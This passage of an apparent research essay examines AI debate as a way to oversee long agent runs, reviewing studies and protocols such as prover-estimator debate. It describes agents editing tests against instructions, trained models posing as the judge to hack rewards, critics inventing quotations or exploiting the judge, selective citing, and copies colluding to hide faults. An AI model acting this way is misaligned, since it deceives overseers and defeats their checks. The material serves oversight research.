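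With only five pairs, this explanation is still a hypothesis, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show which one matters more. The checking rates cover only correct verdicts, so they don't show how often judges who got the answer wrong had trusted the critic without checking. A judge that copied the critic would also match the critic's score.

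Anyone planning a trace debate could still usefully compare the critic with the judge by giving both the same runs, some with known faults, and checking which classifies them better. The result would depend on how much of the trace the judge may read. A judge limited to eight uncited events would do little better than guess, so nearly any critic that reads the whole trace would have an advantage. If the judge is a capable model that can search the trace without limit, a critic built on the same model may have hardly any advantage.

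Checking should be easier with a trace than with these problems, at least when the dispute is about what the agent did. The judge may have to work out by hand what a program returns, but it only has to read a command to check that event 2,730 changed the test settings. A judge that summarizes testimony might still ignore a cited event, so it would help to make the judge write down what each cited event contains before giving a verdict.

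### Are replies worth their cost?

To see what the replies contributed, Elasky and colleagues removed them, leaving the judge with the solution and the critic's opening. In the successful pairs, the two versions led to the same verdict 94–99% of the time, and the short version helped the judge as much as the full debate. The companion post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, reports the same result after adding mathematics problems. For labelling single answers, the researchers therefore suggest a procedure that uses less compute, in which one model answers, another criticises the answer once, and the judge decides.

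Dropping replies from a trace debate because of this experiment would be risky. The experiment's judge already had the whole problem and solution, so a reply could only add argument, whereas a reply in a trace debate can bring in an event the judge has never seen. For example, when the critic cites the edit at event 2,730, the proposer might answer with a message from 2,000 events earlier that allowed the edit. Without a reply, the agent would lose even if that message were real and clear.

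False accusations were also less of a problem in these experiments. The critics mostly erred by accepting wrong solutions, so a proposer seldom had an invented fault to refute. By contrast, the best lone readers of long runs rejected about three in ten valid runs. If critics of traces accuse valid runs that often, replies will be useful mainly for defending those runs.

The result from code and puzzles supports the earlier suggestion to end a debate once neither side has a new event to cite, because the judge would probably miss little.

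### Is this still a debate?

The critic may agree with the proposer, and the companion post calls the format "non-adversarial", so the experiment may show only that a judge benefits from a good assistant. Debate is supposed to work because an honest debater can expose a lie, and this format hardly tests that if neither model has to defend an answer it believes is false.

Elasky and colleagues describe their critic as closer to a verifier than to an advocate, a design they chose to keep the comparison with consultancy fair. They also ask the narrower question of whether the judge can label a stronger model's answers more accurately.

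Both points seem right. The design is realistic for a run in which the agent made an honest mistake, since the proposer would probably believe the mistaken account too. But it provides no evidence about a proposer that tries to hide the edit to the tests.

In an earlier experiment, two of the same researchers, Elasky and Nakasako, found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions (*Inference-Time Generative Debates on Coding and Reasoning Tasks for Scalable Oversight*, 2026). Showing the judge only the debaters' answers, without their arguments, worked at least as well as either method. When both participants were wrong, judges tended to endorse a plausible-sounding argument, and debate made this tendency worse.

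This failure should be rarer with a well-chosen question about a trace, such as whether the agent edited a test, because one of the two debaters must be right. They can still both be wrong about the details. If the agent changed the test settings but the critic cites a harmless edit to the source code, the proposer can show that the accusation is false, and the judge may clear a faulty run. The verdict should therefore be only that the critic failed to prove this accusation.

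More encouragingly, debate on the puzzles gained more than consultancy did when the researchers generated four versions of each speech and selected the best. Better arguments may therefore help debate in particular, though the researchers call their hope for trained debaters speculative.

### Judges who start with the wrong belief

In the 2023 debates about stories, judges began without a strong opinion, which the paper lists as a limitation. A person judging a trace may already have a strong opinion, for instance that the agent is reliable because its last hundred runs were fine.

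Carro and colleagues tested debate on people who already had opinions about the topic. They wrote 100 pairs of claims about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. For example, someone who believes that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed might misjudge a claim about American policy on them in the 1970s. About half the participants began with the correct general belief. Each participant answered, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

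Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% in a separate group that questioned a single consultant. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, in which 53 and 39 ended with the right answer. With groups of that size, the final difference of about nine percentage points could easily be due to chance. The debate group also had more room to improve, because it started below the 50% expected from guessing. The experiment is good evidence that debate corrected some people, but weaker evidence that it works better than consultancy.

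*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, 2025) found that debate beat consultancy by 4–10% when people judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change. People with mainstream beliefs gained the most, up to 15.2% on the COVID-19 claims, while sceptical judges gained 4.7%.

Model judges gave less consistent results in the study by Carro and colleagues. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

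A judge that is already right 85% of the time can lose more from a debate than it can gain. If it abandons 5% of its correct answers after the debate, it has to correct 28% of its wrong answers to break even. The judges in this study also had no source to consult, so they had to rely on plausibility and what they already knew.

The researchers also instructed some model judges to hold a false belief about the topic. Debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13% to 8% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4% to 20%. These figures are hard to interpret because a model that sticks to the false belief may just be following its instructions.

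The warning about model judges matters less when the dispute is about a fact in the trace, because the judge can settle it by opening the cited event, whatever it believed before. In a dispute about judgment, such as whether a developer would have minded an edit, the judge is again choosing between two plausible arguments.

#### Confidence and panels

A judge's confidence may also be more informative when the judge can check something. In this study, 61% of people who read a debate chose the right answer, as did 74% of those who were at least 75% confident. In the story debates by Khan and colleagues, where judges could see verified quotations, the figure for confident judges was 94%. The tasks differ in many other ways, so the quotations may not explain the whole difference. Still, it would be sensible to check how often confident judges are right about traces before accepting their verdicts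 without review.

Several people can also judge the same debate. When Carro and colleagues combined people's independent answers by vote, group accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further. When model judges had to reach a consensus, their group accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, mostly because panels with a correct majority gave it up. Panels of seven copies of a model were no better than panels of three.

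These results probably apply to traces too, since pressure to agree doesn't depend on the subject. If a dispute is important enough for three judges, they should vote without conferring. For the web shop's debate, three judges would need 27 minutes of reading in total, instead of nine for one judge.

### Letting the debaters change their minds

A debater with a fixed position has to keep defending it even after seeing that it is wrong. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* tests an alternative in which both models try to find the right answer. In each turn, they identify the premise or step on which they disagree, and each model then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge gives the final answer.

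The study used multiple-choice questions from three expert-level collections, keeping 620 on which two expert models disagreed and one was right. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, both weak by current standards.

| What the judge received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| A debate between fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both experts | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 62.1% |

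Debate did worse than Disagreement Resolution in 10 of 12 combinations of judge, experts and question set. It also did worse in 8 of 12 than showing the judge two separate arguments, so reading the experts' replies to each other apparently hurt judges more than it helped them. One of the two experts was always right, so picking between them at random would have scored 50%, slightly more than the debate average.

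The judge did very little in the winning method. Each pair of experts reached agreement on at least 96% of questions, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their joint answer in 605 of 607 cases. If it had always taken the initial answer of the better expert in each pair, the average would have been 64.6%, higher than with any of the protocols, but it would have had to know which expert was better. The figures also imply that on roughly a third of the questions, the experts agreed on the wrong answer after one of them had started with the right one.

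The comparison assumes that the experts are honest and follow their instructions, so it is dangerous to clear an agent because they agree. If the proposer persuades the critic that the edit to the test settings was fine, the judge sees them agree and has no reason to open event 2,730. The judge would also see them agree if the run had a fault that neither model noticed.

Two parts of the method, looking for the crux and letting debaters concede, still seem useful for traces. Looking for the crux is similar to requiring each reply to narrow the dispute, and it may work even better when the crux is a numbered event. If the proposer concedes that the developer's permission was for a different file, the judge can rely on that because it goes against the proposer's own side. A critic's withdrawal is less reliable and needs the same spot checks as a run the critic accepts from the start.

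### How weak can the judge be?

A judge doesn't need to be good at the task to benefit from debate. Gemini 3 Flash solved one puzzle in eight on its own and still gained 14 points. Checking one square that a critic has pointed out is much easier than discovering the rule for the whole grid. The smaller gpt-oss model solved 59% of its programming problems but gained almost nothing from debate.

Debate seems to help only judges above a certain size. Judges with about 4 billion parameters did poorly in three studies. Qwen3-4B gained nothing from the critic in the programming debates, and Gemma-3-4B lost a third of its accuracy in the debates on science and technology. In the study of Disagreement Resolution, Gemma-3-4B averaged 47% after debates and 55% after reading separate arguments.

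The result of that last comparison also depended on the judge's strength. With one pair of experts, Disagreement Resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges, but debate led by about 3 points for the stronger ones. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found a similar trend on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The judge's performance rose with its general ability, while the debaters' results stayed constant, as expected when improvements on both sides cancel out.

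For traces, how capable the judge must be probably depends on the dispute. A small model may be able to confirm that a command changed a file, but it also has to recognise whether the change matters. Suppose the proposer cites event 1,604, where the agent corrected the order code. A weak judge could open that event, find the claim true, and then trust the proposer about the tests too. More chances to check claims won't help if the judge checks ones that are true but irrelevant. This is another reason to make each debater state which rule or claim an event bears on.

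### What the score should measure

Whether debate looks helpful can depend on how researchers score it. Accuracy is misleading when faults are rare. If 20 of 1,000 runs break a rule, a judge who accepts every run is right 98% of the time but misses all 20 violations.

Macro-F1, which Elasky and colleagues used, avoids this because it counts both classes equally. But a judge's macro-F1 can rise just because it accepts fewer solutions, even if it has learned nothing. Suppose 60% of solutions are correct. A judge who always accepts them scores about 38%, and one who tosses a coin scores about 49%. That difference of 11 or 12 points is nearly as large as the gain from debate in the successful pairs, though the coin-tossing judge is less accurate (50% against 60%).

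Consultancy makes judges more likely to agree with the consultant, so adding a critic might help merely by making them stricter. The error rates mostly rule this out. If the critic had only made judges stricter, they would have rejected more correct solutions as well as more wrong ones, but they did not reject more correct ones. Trials on traces should therefore report how often judges accept wrong work and how often they reject correct work, as the studies of lone reviewers do.

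Neither score shows whether lying helps an agent. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that earlier debate experiments don't generalise to other protocols, and proposes a measure called the agent score difference. This is an agent's score when it argues for the truth minus its score when it argues for a falsehood. A good protocol makes the difference large.

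In this invented example, the agent's score is how often the judge accepts its account. The agent gives an honest account 90% of the time.

| | Honest account accepted | False account accepted | Judge's accuracy | Agent score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 95% | 45% | 91% | 50 points |
| Debate | 85% | 15% | 85% | 70 points |

Consultancy has the higher accuracy in this example because the judge mostly hears honest accounts and accepts nearly all of them. But the judge also accepts almost half of the false ones, so an agent with something to hide would much prefer consultancy to debate. If agents became less honest, consultancy's accuracy would fall, while debate's would stay at 85%.

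The published figures for Disagreement Resolution can't provide such a comparison, because both experts were trying to find the right answer and neither had to defend a lie. In a trace debate, researchers could measure the difference by writing two final reports for the same faulty run, one that admits the edit to the test settings and one that conceals it, and having a proposer defend each as true. The judge would have to decide whether the report is true. If the judge instead decided whether the agent broke the instruction, the honest report would also lose, and the agent would gain nothing by admitting the edit.

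## Can a dishonest debater win when the trace is accurate?

With an accurate trace, the judge can catch a debater who lies about what the agent did. But people often want to know something the trace can't show directly, such as whether the agent's new code is safe to release. A debater can defend a false answer with an argument whose mistake nobody can find.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

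In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe debates between people about physics problems. They chose judges who reasoned carefully but got at least one easy physics question wrong. The dishonest debaters used several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop most of them. One trick was to use an ambiguous word and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. For AI debaters, the solution was to save a copy of the debater when it used the word, so that the opponent could ask the copy what it had meant. The researchers found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments.

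RSA-2048, a number hundreds of digits long, illustrates the problem. A quick test shows that it has prime factors smaller than itself, but finding them is far too hard. The dishonest debater claims that it has no such factors, arguing that none are below some number X and none are above it. At least one of those claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which.

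A debater can build such arguments with a general method. To defend a false conclusion F, it picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and claims both "A" and "A implies F". If A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first one is. The debater can split each claim again in the same way, which gives four claims, exactly one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false. The debater doesn't know which one either, so the opponent can't get it to reveal the flaw.

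An agent's run could produce a similar argument. Suppose an agent rewrote the web shop's checkout to handle several orders at once. The proposer says that the new code never charges a customer twice, because the agent made 50 changes and each of them is sound. The trace records all 50 accurately. The critic has seen a lot of code like this and is almost certain that two orders arriving together can cause a double charge, but it can't tell which change causes the problem. The judge opens changes 17 and 31 and finds nothing wrong with either.

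Now suppose all 50 changes are sound, but a dishonest critic insists that there must be a fault somewhere. The judge sees the same thing in both cases. If the judge accepts doubts that don't identify a specific fault, a dishonest critic can defeat any faultless run, but if the judge ignores them, the obfuscated argument wins.

The judge could read all 50 changes, but this helps only if a person can tell whether a change is sound by reading it. If the soundness of each change depends on 50 claims about the surrounding code, and each of those claims depends on 50 more, there are 125,000 claims at the lowest level, and perhaps only one of them is false.

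Obfuscated arguments are mainly a danger in debates about whether the agent's work is correct or safe. A dispute about whether the agent edited a test is much less vulnerable to them, because a critic who knows of the edit can cite it in the trace.

The critic's silence would be more informative if the judge knew how often the critic finds faults that exist. Barnes and Christiano list not knowing this as one of the conditions for the problem. One could plant faults in copies of the checkout code and see how many the critic finds. Suppose one in ten such rewrites has a fault. If the critic finds 90% of planted faults but finds nothing in this rewrite, the chance of a fault falls from 10% to about 1%. If it finds only 10% of them, the chance falls only to about 9%. This assumes that real faults are no harder to find than planted ones.

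### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate so that an honest critic can win without locating the flaw. The proposer becomes the prover and the critic becomes the estimator, whose only task is to state probabilities. In the version of 23 July 2026, the debate runs like this:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, for instance whether the new checkout always charges correctly.
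2. The estimator states the probability that the correct answer is yes.
3. The prover says whether this probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims. A rule fixed in advance combines the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the whole claim.
4. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
5. A trusted random draw picks a set of answers according to these probabilities, and the rule combines them. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
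6. The prover picks the subclaim whose probability it thinks is most wrong, and the debate returns to step 3 with that subclaim.
7. When a subclaim is simple enough, a person judges it. The prover gains or loses the difference between the person's answer and the estimator's probability, depending on whether it named the right direction.

The rewards are zero-sum, and the stakes grow with each round, so the person's judgment counts most. The prover also gets a small reward at the start if its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's first probability.

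Suppose one of the 50 changes is faulty and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each change a 98% chance of being sound. The prover has to challenge one of these estimates and can only choose at random. In 49 cases out of 50, the change is sound and the prover gains 0.02. In the remaining case, it loses 0.98. On average it gains nothing, so it no longer benefits from making an obfuscated argument.

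The paper proves two guarantees. Let d be the number of times the debate splits a claim, and let ρ measure how much errors about the subclaims can affect the conclusion.

- Completeness: if an honest prover can answer every subclaim and its splits are stable, its expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does.
- Soundness: for every prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to at most p/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here p is the share of questions the prover answers correctly, and η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation.

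A prover that is right 60% of the time therefore gets at most about 60% of the payoff guaranteed to an honest prover. This limit holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still get a particular run wrong.

The soundness guarantee is also hard to use. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but it constructs the estimator with a procedure that needs the true answers. Nobody can run that procedure, so training would have to find the estimator. The estimator's computation also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in one split. With 50 subclaims, this factor has 46 digits, so in practice the prover would have to split claims into a few parts at a time.

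### Why an argument with 50 steps is unstable

Suppose 50 independent steps must all be sound. If each is sound with probability 0.98, the whole run is sound with probability 0.98^50, or about 0.36. If each is sound with probability 0.99, that rises to about 0.61. A difference of one percentage point per step can therefore change whether the run is more likely sound or faulty, and hardly anyone can judge code that precisely. In the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano found that judges often had to be at least 99% confident about a single small claim for the honest side to win, a requirement they thought was probably unreasonable.

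The steps may not be independent either. If each step is sound with a probability of 0.98, the probability for the whole run could be almost anything:

| How the possible faults are related | Probability that all 50 steps are sound |
|---|---|
| Exactly one step is faulty, and it could be any of them | 0 |
| The faults are independent | 0.36 |
| Either every step is faulty or none is | 0.98 |

The stability condition takes all these cases into account. Let z be the true answers to the subclaims and M the rule that combines them. Let z′ be a random set of answers in which each answer differs from the true one with a probability of at most ε. The split is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every such z′,

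P[M(z′) ≠ M(z)] ≤ ρ · ε.

In other words, if the probability of each subclaim is off by at most ε, the probability of the conclusion is off by at most ρε. An earlier version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities (the chance that one subclaim is true given the answers to others), which left an error in its main theorem. Three of the authors found and corrected the error. The July version uses the overall probability of each subclaim, as in the table.

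When a conclusion needs all 50 of its steps to be sound, ρ is 50, because errors of 0.02 per step can be enough to reverse the conclusion with certainty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a claim that most studies support a drug. If two thirds of the studies support it, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to change the result, so ρ is 4. For a simple vote like this, ρ is the number of supporting claims divided by the number that would have to be wrong.

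These numbers are why a faultless run can fail. Suppose ρ is set to 4 and the prover splits its claim once, into the 50 steps. Against an honest estimator, the prover gets 1/4², or 0.0625. A dishonest estimator can say that the code is certainly faulty, that exactly one step is to blame, and that it could be any of them. This account is consistent, so the prover gains nothing from the random draw. The prover challenges one step, the judge confirms that the step is sound, and the prover gets 0.02. That is less than a third of what it would have got against an honest estimator, so the estimator benefits from lying. In the drug example, the estimator would have to be wrong by 0.25 about at least one study, and it would lose more by lying than it saved.

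Setting ρ to 50 would restore the guarantee for the faultless run, but the honest prover's payoff would shrink to 1/2,500. Splitting the steps into pairs doesn't help much, because although each pair has a ρ of only 2, it takes six splits to reach single steps, and 2^6 is 64. For an argument like this, the protocol saves no significant work over checking steps at random.

The soundness guarantee doesn't depend on stability, so a dishonest prover can't avoid it by choosing an unstable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues deliberately let the protocol reject some correct arguments, because it can't distinguish correct but unstable arguments from false ones.

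*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, from October 2026, gives the critic a simpler job. The critic either shows that the argument is too sensitive, in which case the prover loses, or picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the rule that combines the subclaims. It doesn't need to know which subclaim is false. In the paper's example, an agent doing social science research claims that two thirds of the published papers support one of its assumptions. If most of them don't, a random pick among the supposedly favourable papers exposes a false claim at least a quarter of the time, so ten debates would expose one about 94% of the time. If the agent claims that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, a single error could reverse the result, so the critic may object that the argument is too sensitive.

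This protocol works for every question, not just on average, and the honest critic can use the same strategy against every opponent. But it still needs on the order of ρ^d debates. With three splits and a ρ of 4, one debate catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1 in 64. If all 50 subclaims must be true at every level, the guaranteed probability falls to 1 in 125,000. The paper also proves that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it uses only people's judgments, without access to how they reach them.

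### Can a long run have a stable argument?

Neither paper tests its protocol on real agents, and nobody seems to have measured ρ for an agent's run. The answer probably depends on the claim.

"No event broke a rule" is a very unstable claim. In a run of 4,096 events, every one must comply, so ρ is 4,096. More evidence of good behaviour doesn't help, because one deleted database makes the claim false even if the other 4,095 events were harmless. If the rule is precise, it may be better to have software check every event. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar split, with a proof checker for mathematical claims and debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

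A claim that the finished work is correct is more promising, because the prover doesn't have to defend every step that led to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a programmer who supplies enough tests that the code is probably right, even if a reviewer has doubts about each test. For the new checkout, the prover could cite nine separately written tests that each send thousands of orders at once. If all nine pass, and five valid tests would be enough to convince us, then ρ is 9/5, or 1.8. If each test had a 10% chance of being invalid, the conclusion would be wrong at most 18% of the time, whether or not the errors were correlated.

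This works only if the tests overlap. If the nine tests each cover a different feature, all nine must be valid, so ρ is 9 again. The 10% figure is also far too low if all nine tests use the same simulator and it never actually sends two orders at the same moment.

Checkpoints can shorten the argument. Suppose an agent moves a customer database to a new server in 50 steps. If a comparison at the end shows that every record matches the original, that one claim establishes the result, and the debaters don't have to argue over whether each of the 50 steps was sound. But like any check of the final state, the comparison would miss harm done along the way, such as sending a copy of the data to a stranger.

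### When every statement is true

A debater can also mislead people while winning honestly. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater proves that it is, but chooses evidence that hints at neglected maintenance, so readers also form an opinion about whether the bridge was neglected, which nobody debated.

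Holland and colleagues distinguish the debater's task objective, which is to win, from a latent objective, which is any other goal it pursues through the debate. The danger, which they call "task-admissible latent optimisation", is that the debater optimises for the latent objective while keeping a good enough chance of winning. It can do this because there are usually many ways to win.

A critic of an agent's run can also choose which evidence to cite. Suppose the web shop's agent changed the time zone in the test settings and corrected a typo in another test file. Either edit proves that the agent broke the instruction. A dishonest critic could protect the agent's reputation by citing only the typo correction. Every quotation would be genuine and the verdict would be correct, but the developer might leave the time zone change in place.

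The paper supports its argument with a mathematical proof of concept and no experiment on language models. It uses a form of doubly-efficient debate in which the prover reports a probability at every step of a computation. The prover shifts each report up or down by a small amount Δ, depending on a hidden yes-or-no fact. If Δ is below 1/(16d), where d here is a precision setting of at least 150, an honest critic will almost never notice the shifts. The prover's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of what it would be with exact reports. The information about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of steps, until it levels off.

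This proven leak is very slow. Even with the largest permitted shift, Δ²T reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps, so the theorem has little bearing on a run of a few thousand events. A debater has much more freedom in choosing which events to cite, and in what order, than in making tiny changes to a probability. Holland and colleagues cite *Lying with Truths* by Hu and colleagues (2026) as evidence that language models can manipulate beliefs without making directly false claims.

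As a partial remedy, they let the critic object to a shift that persists over many steps. With a window of 256 steps, an honest prover still wins at least 60% of the time, while one that shifts its reports by 1/(16d) or more wins less than 1% of the time. The judge then has to check every step in the window instead of one, and the method catches only shifts that continue in the same direction.

For a trace debate, it might be more practical to make the critic list every violation it found. If the harness also logs which events the critic opened, the developer can see that it read event 2,730 and didn't mention it. Barnes and Christiano addressed a related trick, in which true claims together give a false impression of the answer. They let the opponent choose, in each round, to debate which answer was better given everything both sides had said. That wouldn't help with the typo, because the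 citation supports the right answer.

### Collusion and shared blind spots

All these protocols rely on an opponent that objects when it should. In a single debate, the zero-sum reward gives the critic a reason to object, but over many debates this reason can disappear. If two copies of a model take turns as proposer and critic, and each keeps quiet about the other's faults, each regains as proposer the reward it loses as critic. The copies might not need to communicate to do this, since they tend to act alike.

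One response to collusion is to use debaters from different developers and hide from each who its opponent is. Another is to plant faults in some runs and penalise a critic that fails to report them. The planted faults have to look like real ones, because a critic that recognises them could report only those. A third model could review some of the runs the critic accepted, though it might collude too.

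Two critics can also both stay silent about a fault without intending to deceive, because they share blind spots. Suppose each critic misses four of 20 faulty runs. If their mistakes are unrelated, they both miss fewer than one of the 20 on average. If they have exactly the same blind spots, they both miss the same four. Models from different developers probably fall somewhere in between, because they learn from much of the same text. One can estimate the overlap by giving both critics the same runs with known faults and comparing which ones they miss, but this test doesn't cover kinds of fault that nobody thought to include.

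Prover-estimator debate doesn't solve this problem on its own. If the faulty change looks as convincing to the estimator as it does to the prover, the estimator will give it a high probability of being correct, and the prover will have no reason to challenge that. The person who judges the last subclaim can make the same mistake, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as an open problem. If most programmers would wrongly accept one of the 50 changes to the checkout, the judge will probably accept it too.

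## Can verdicts train agents or stop them in time?

A verdict on an agent's run can serve as a reward in training, as the result of an audit, or as permission for an action the agent is about to take. The consequences of a wrong or late verdict depend on the use.

| Use of the verdict | If it clears something faulty | If it condemns something sound | If it comes late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward after a training run | The agent learns to repeat the fault | The agent learns to avoid acceptable work | Training slows down |
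| Audit of a sample of finished runs | The fault continues in later runs | Somebody investigates for nothing | More faulty runs take place |
| Decision before an action takes effect | The harm happens and may be permanent | Useful work stops | The agent sits idle or acts unchecked |

Training can tolerate many random errors in the verdicts because each verdict is one of thousands. Systematic errors do more harm because the agent learns to exploit them. When a verdict determines whether an irreversible action goes ahead, even one random error can be disastrous.

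### Training with debate

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high reward. If another model judges its work and decides the reward, the trained model tends to discover the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* is probably the most detailed test of whether a critic can prevent this. In it, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems.

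The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed unchanged throughout. It could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

The same model acted as the proposer, which wrote a solution, and the critic, which attacked one. The judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. If six of the eight votes favoured the proposer, it got 0.75 and the critic got 0.25. For comparison, the researchers also trained the model with the judge but no critic, and with a program that checked its answers against the correct ones.

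| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on problems held back from training |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers, which is only two percentage points. The researchers calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was higher, but they admit this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

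The results after the peak matter more, because a developer can't see the peak on a task without known answers and so can't stop training there. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts tracked the correct answers for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

The model without a critic learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or as its opponent. By 30% of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's written assessments also became more superficial and shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

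#### Critics exploit the judge too

In early trials without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words restored the balance. The researchers think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless rules restrain them. They concede that a short limit can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

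The critic's standard instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, since a critic whose reward is 1 − r gains nothing by agreeing. Training will override instructions to be fair if the reward contradicts them. This is a problem for trace debates, where a critic allowed to accept sound runs would avoid most false accusations.

The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when the researchers rewarded it for doing so, using the known answers. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too hard to persuade or its votes were too noisy.

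The researchers also tried a weaker judge that had to answer in fewer than 50 words without reasoning first. Against this judge, the critic learned to invent quotations and to claim falsely that the proposer had misread the problem. Letting the proposer reply raised accuracy nearly to that of the normal judge with a critic and no reply. In a trace debate, software that checks citations would expose invented quotations, but it wouldn't stop a critic from exaggerating the importance of a genuine one.

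In *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. Debate raised the proposer's accuracy more than consultancy did, but less than rewarding correct answers directly. In the longer of the two debate formats, however, the critic increasingly got the judge to reject correct solutions.

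The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. It also learned to call a solution correct in its first turn and then attack it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. In a trace debate, a rule against new citations in the last statement would block this tactic, as long as every accusation must have a citation.

The proposer improved while the judge was getting worse. This is possible because, in this kind of training, an attempt only has to score higher than other attempts at the same problem. A judge that rejects most solutions can still provide a useful training signal if it rejects the good ones a little less often, but its verdicts become useless for audits. The accuracy results come from one random seed, and Wells and colleagues treat them as an illustration rather than a fair comparison of methods. With a judge as strong as the debaters, the methods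 were no longer clearly different.

Researchers don't agree on whether the critic needs training. In early trials at Google DeepMind, training with a fixed critic did no better than training without a critic, and the researchers concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, imitated training by selecting the best of up to 20 attempts on ten coding problems. Adding a critic stopped the proposer from overfitting to the judge, but optimising the critic brought no significant further gain. A fixed critic would have practical advantages for traces, because it can't learn new tricks during training and a developer can test it beforehand on runs with known faults.

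### From mathematics answers to agent runs

The Google DeepMind researchers mention summaries of coding agents' trajectories as a kind of task that might need debate, but they tested only mathematics. Agent runs would make such training much more expensive. Wells and colleagues estimate that one training run of 100 steps, with 512 debates per step, cost $250. If both debaters in each of those 51,200 debates read a trace as long as the web shop's (1.1 million tokens), the reading alone would cost about $13,500 at the same price per token, and the 51,200 agent runs would cost extra.

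Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. If each training step has to wait for five-hour runs, 100 steps take three weeks, even when all the runs in a step happen in parallel.

The word limit is less of a problem than it looks, because citations are short. For example, "Event 2,730 changes the time zone in the tests folder, which event 1 forbids" has 14 words. But a critic might learn to overwhelm the judge with citations instead, so the number of cited events needs a limit too.

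Training also makes gaps in the trace more dangerous. Suppose the harness records direct edits but not changes made by scripts. An agent that sometimes edits tests through a script will lose fewer debates over those edits than over direct ones, so training will make it use scripts more often, even if it doesn't know about the gap.

#### Which action deserves the reward?

One verdict on a mathematics solution is a fairly precise signal because the solution is short. An agent's run may contain 2,000 actions, and a single verdict on the run doesn't show which of them mattered.

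Suppose the shop's agent attempts its task eight times. Six runs comply and receive a reward of 1, and two break the rule about tests and receive 0, for an average of 0.75. Methods like the one used by Wells and colleagues compare each attempt with this average. They make everything the agent did in the compliant runs slightly more likely and everything it did in the faulty runs less likely, so the correct repair at event 1,604 gets the same penalty as the forbidden edit at event 2,730. Over many runs these unfair penalties should cancel out, because good repairs occur in compliant runs too, but this could take far more runs than is practical for a developer.

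A debate produces more than a single number because the critic has to cite an event, so the developer could penalise only the cited action. But the cited event proves the fault and may not have caused it. If an agent misreads a price and later charges it to a customer, penalising only the charge might teach the agent to avoid charging customers rather than to read prices carefully.

A more reliable method would adapt how Google DeepMind's researchers trained multi-turn debates. They kept the earlier turns fixed, generated several versions of one turn, and continued the debate from each version. With a snapshot of the machine from just before event 2,730, a developer could have the agent choose its action again eight times, let each run continue, and compare the verdicts. The eight continuations would add about 11,000 events, 2.7 times the length of the original run. That may be practical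 for one disputed action but not for all 2,000.

### If the reward depends on the agent's reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) helps explain why an agent's written reasoning can reveal its intent. Training rewards a model's outputs but usually not its reasoning, so the reasoning may contain things that training has removed from the outputs, such as a plan to misbehave.

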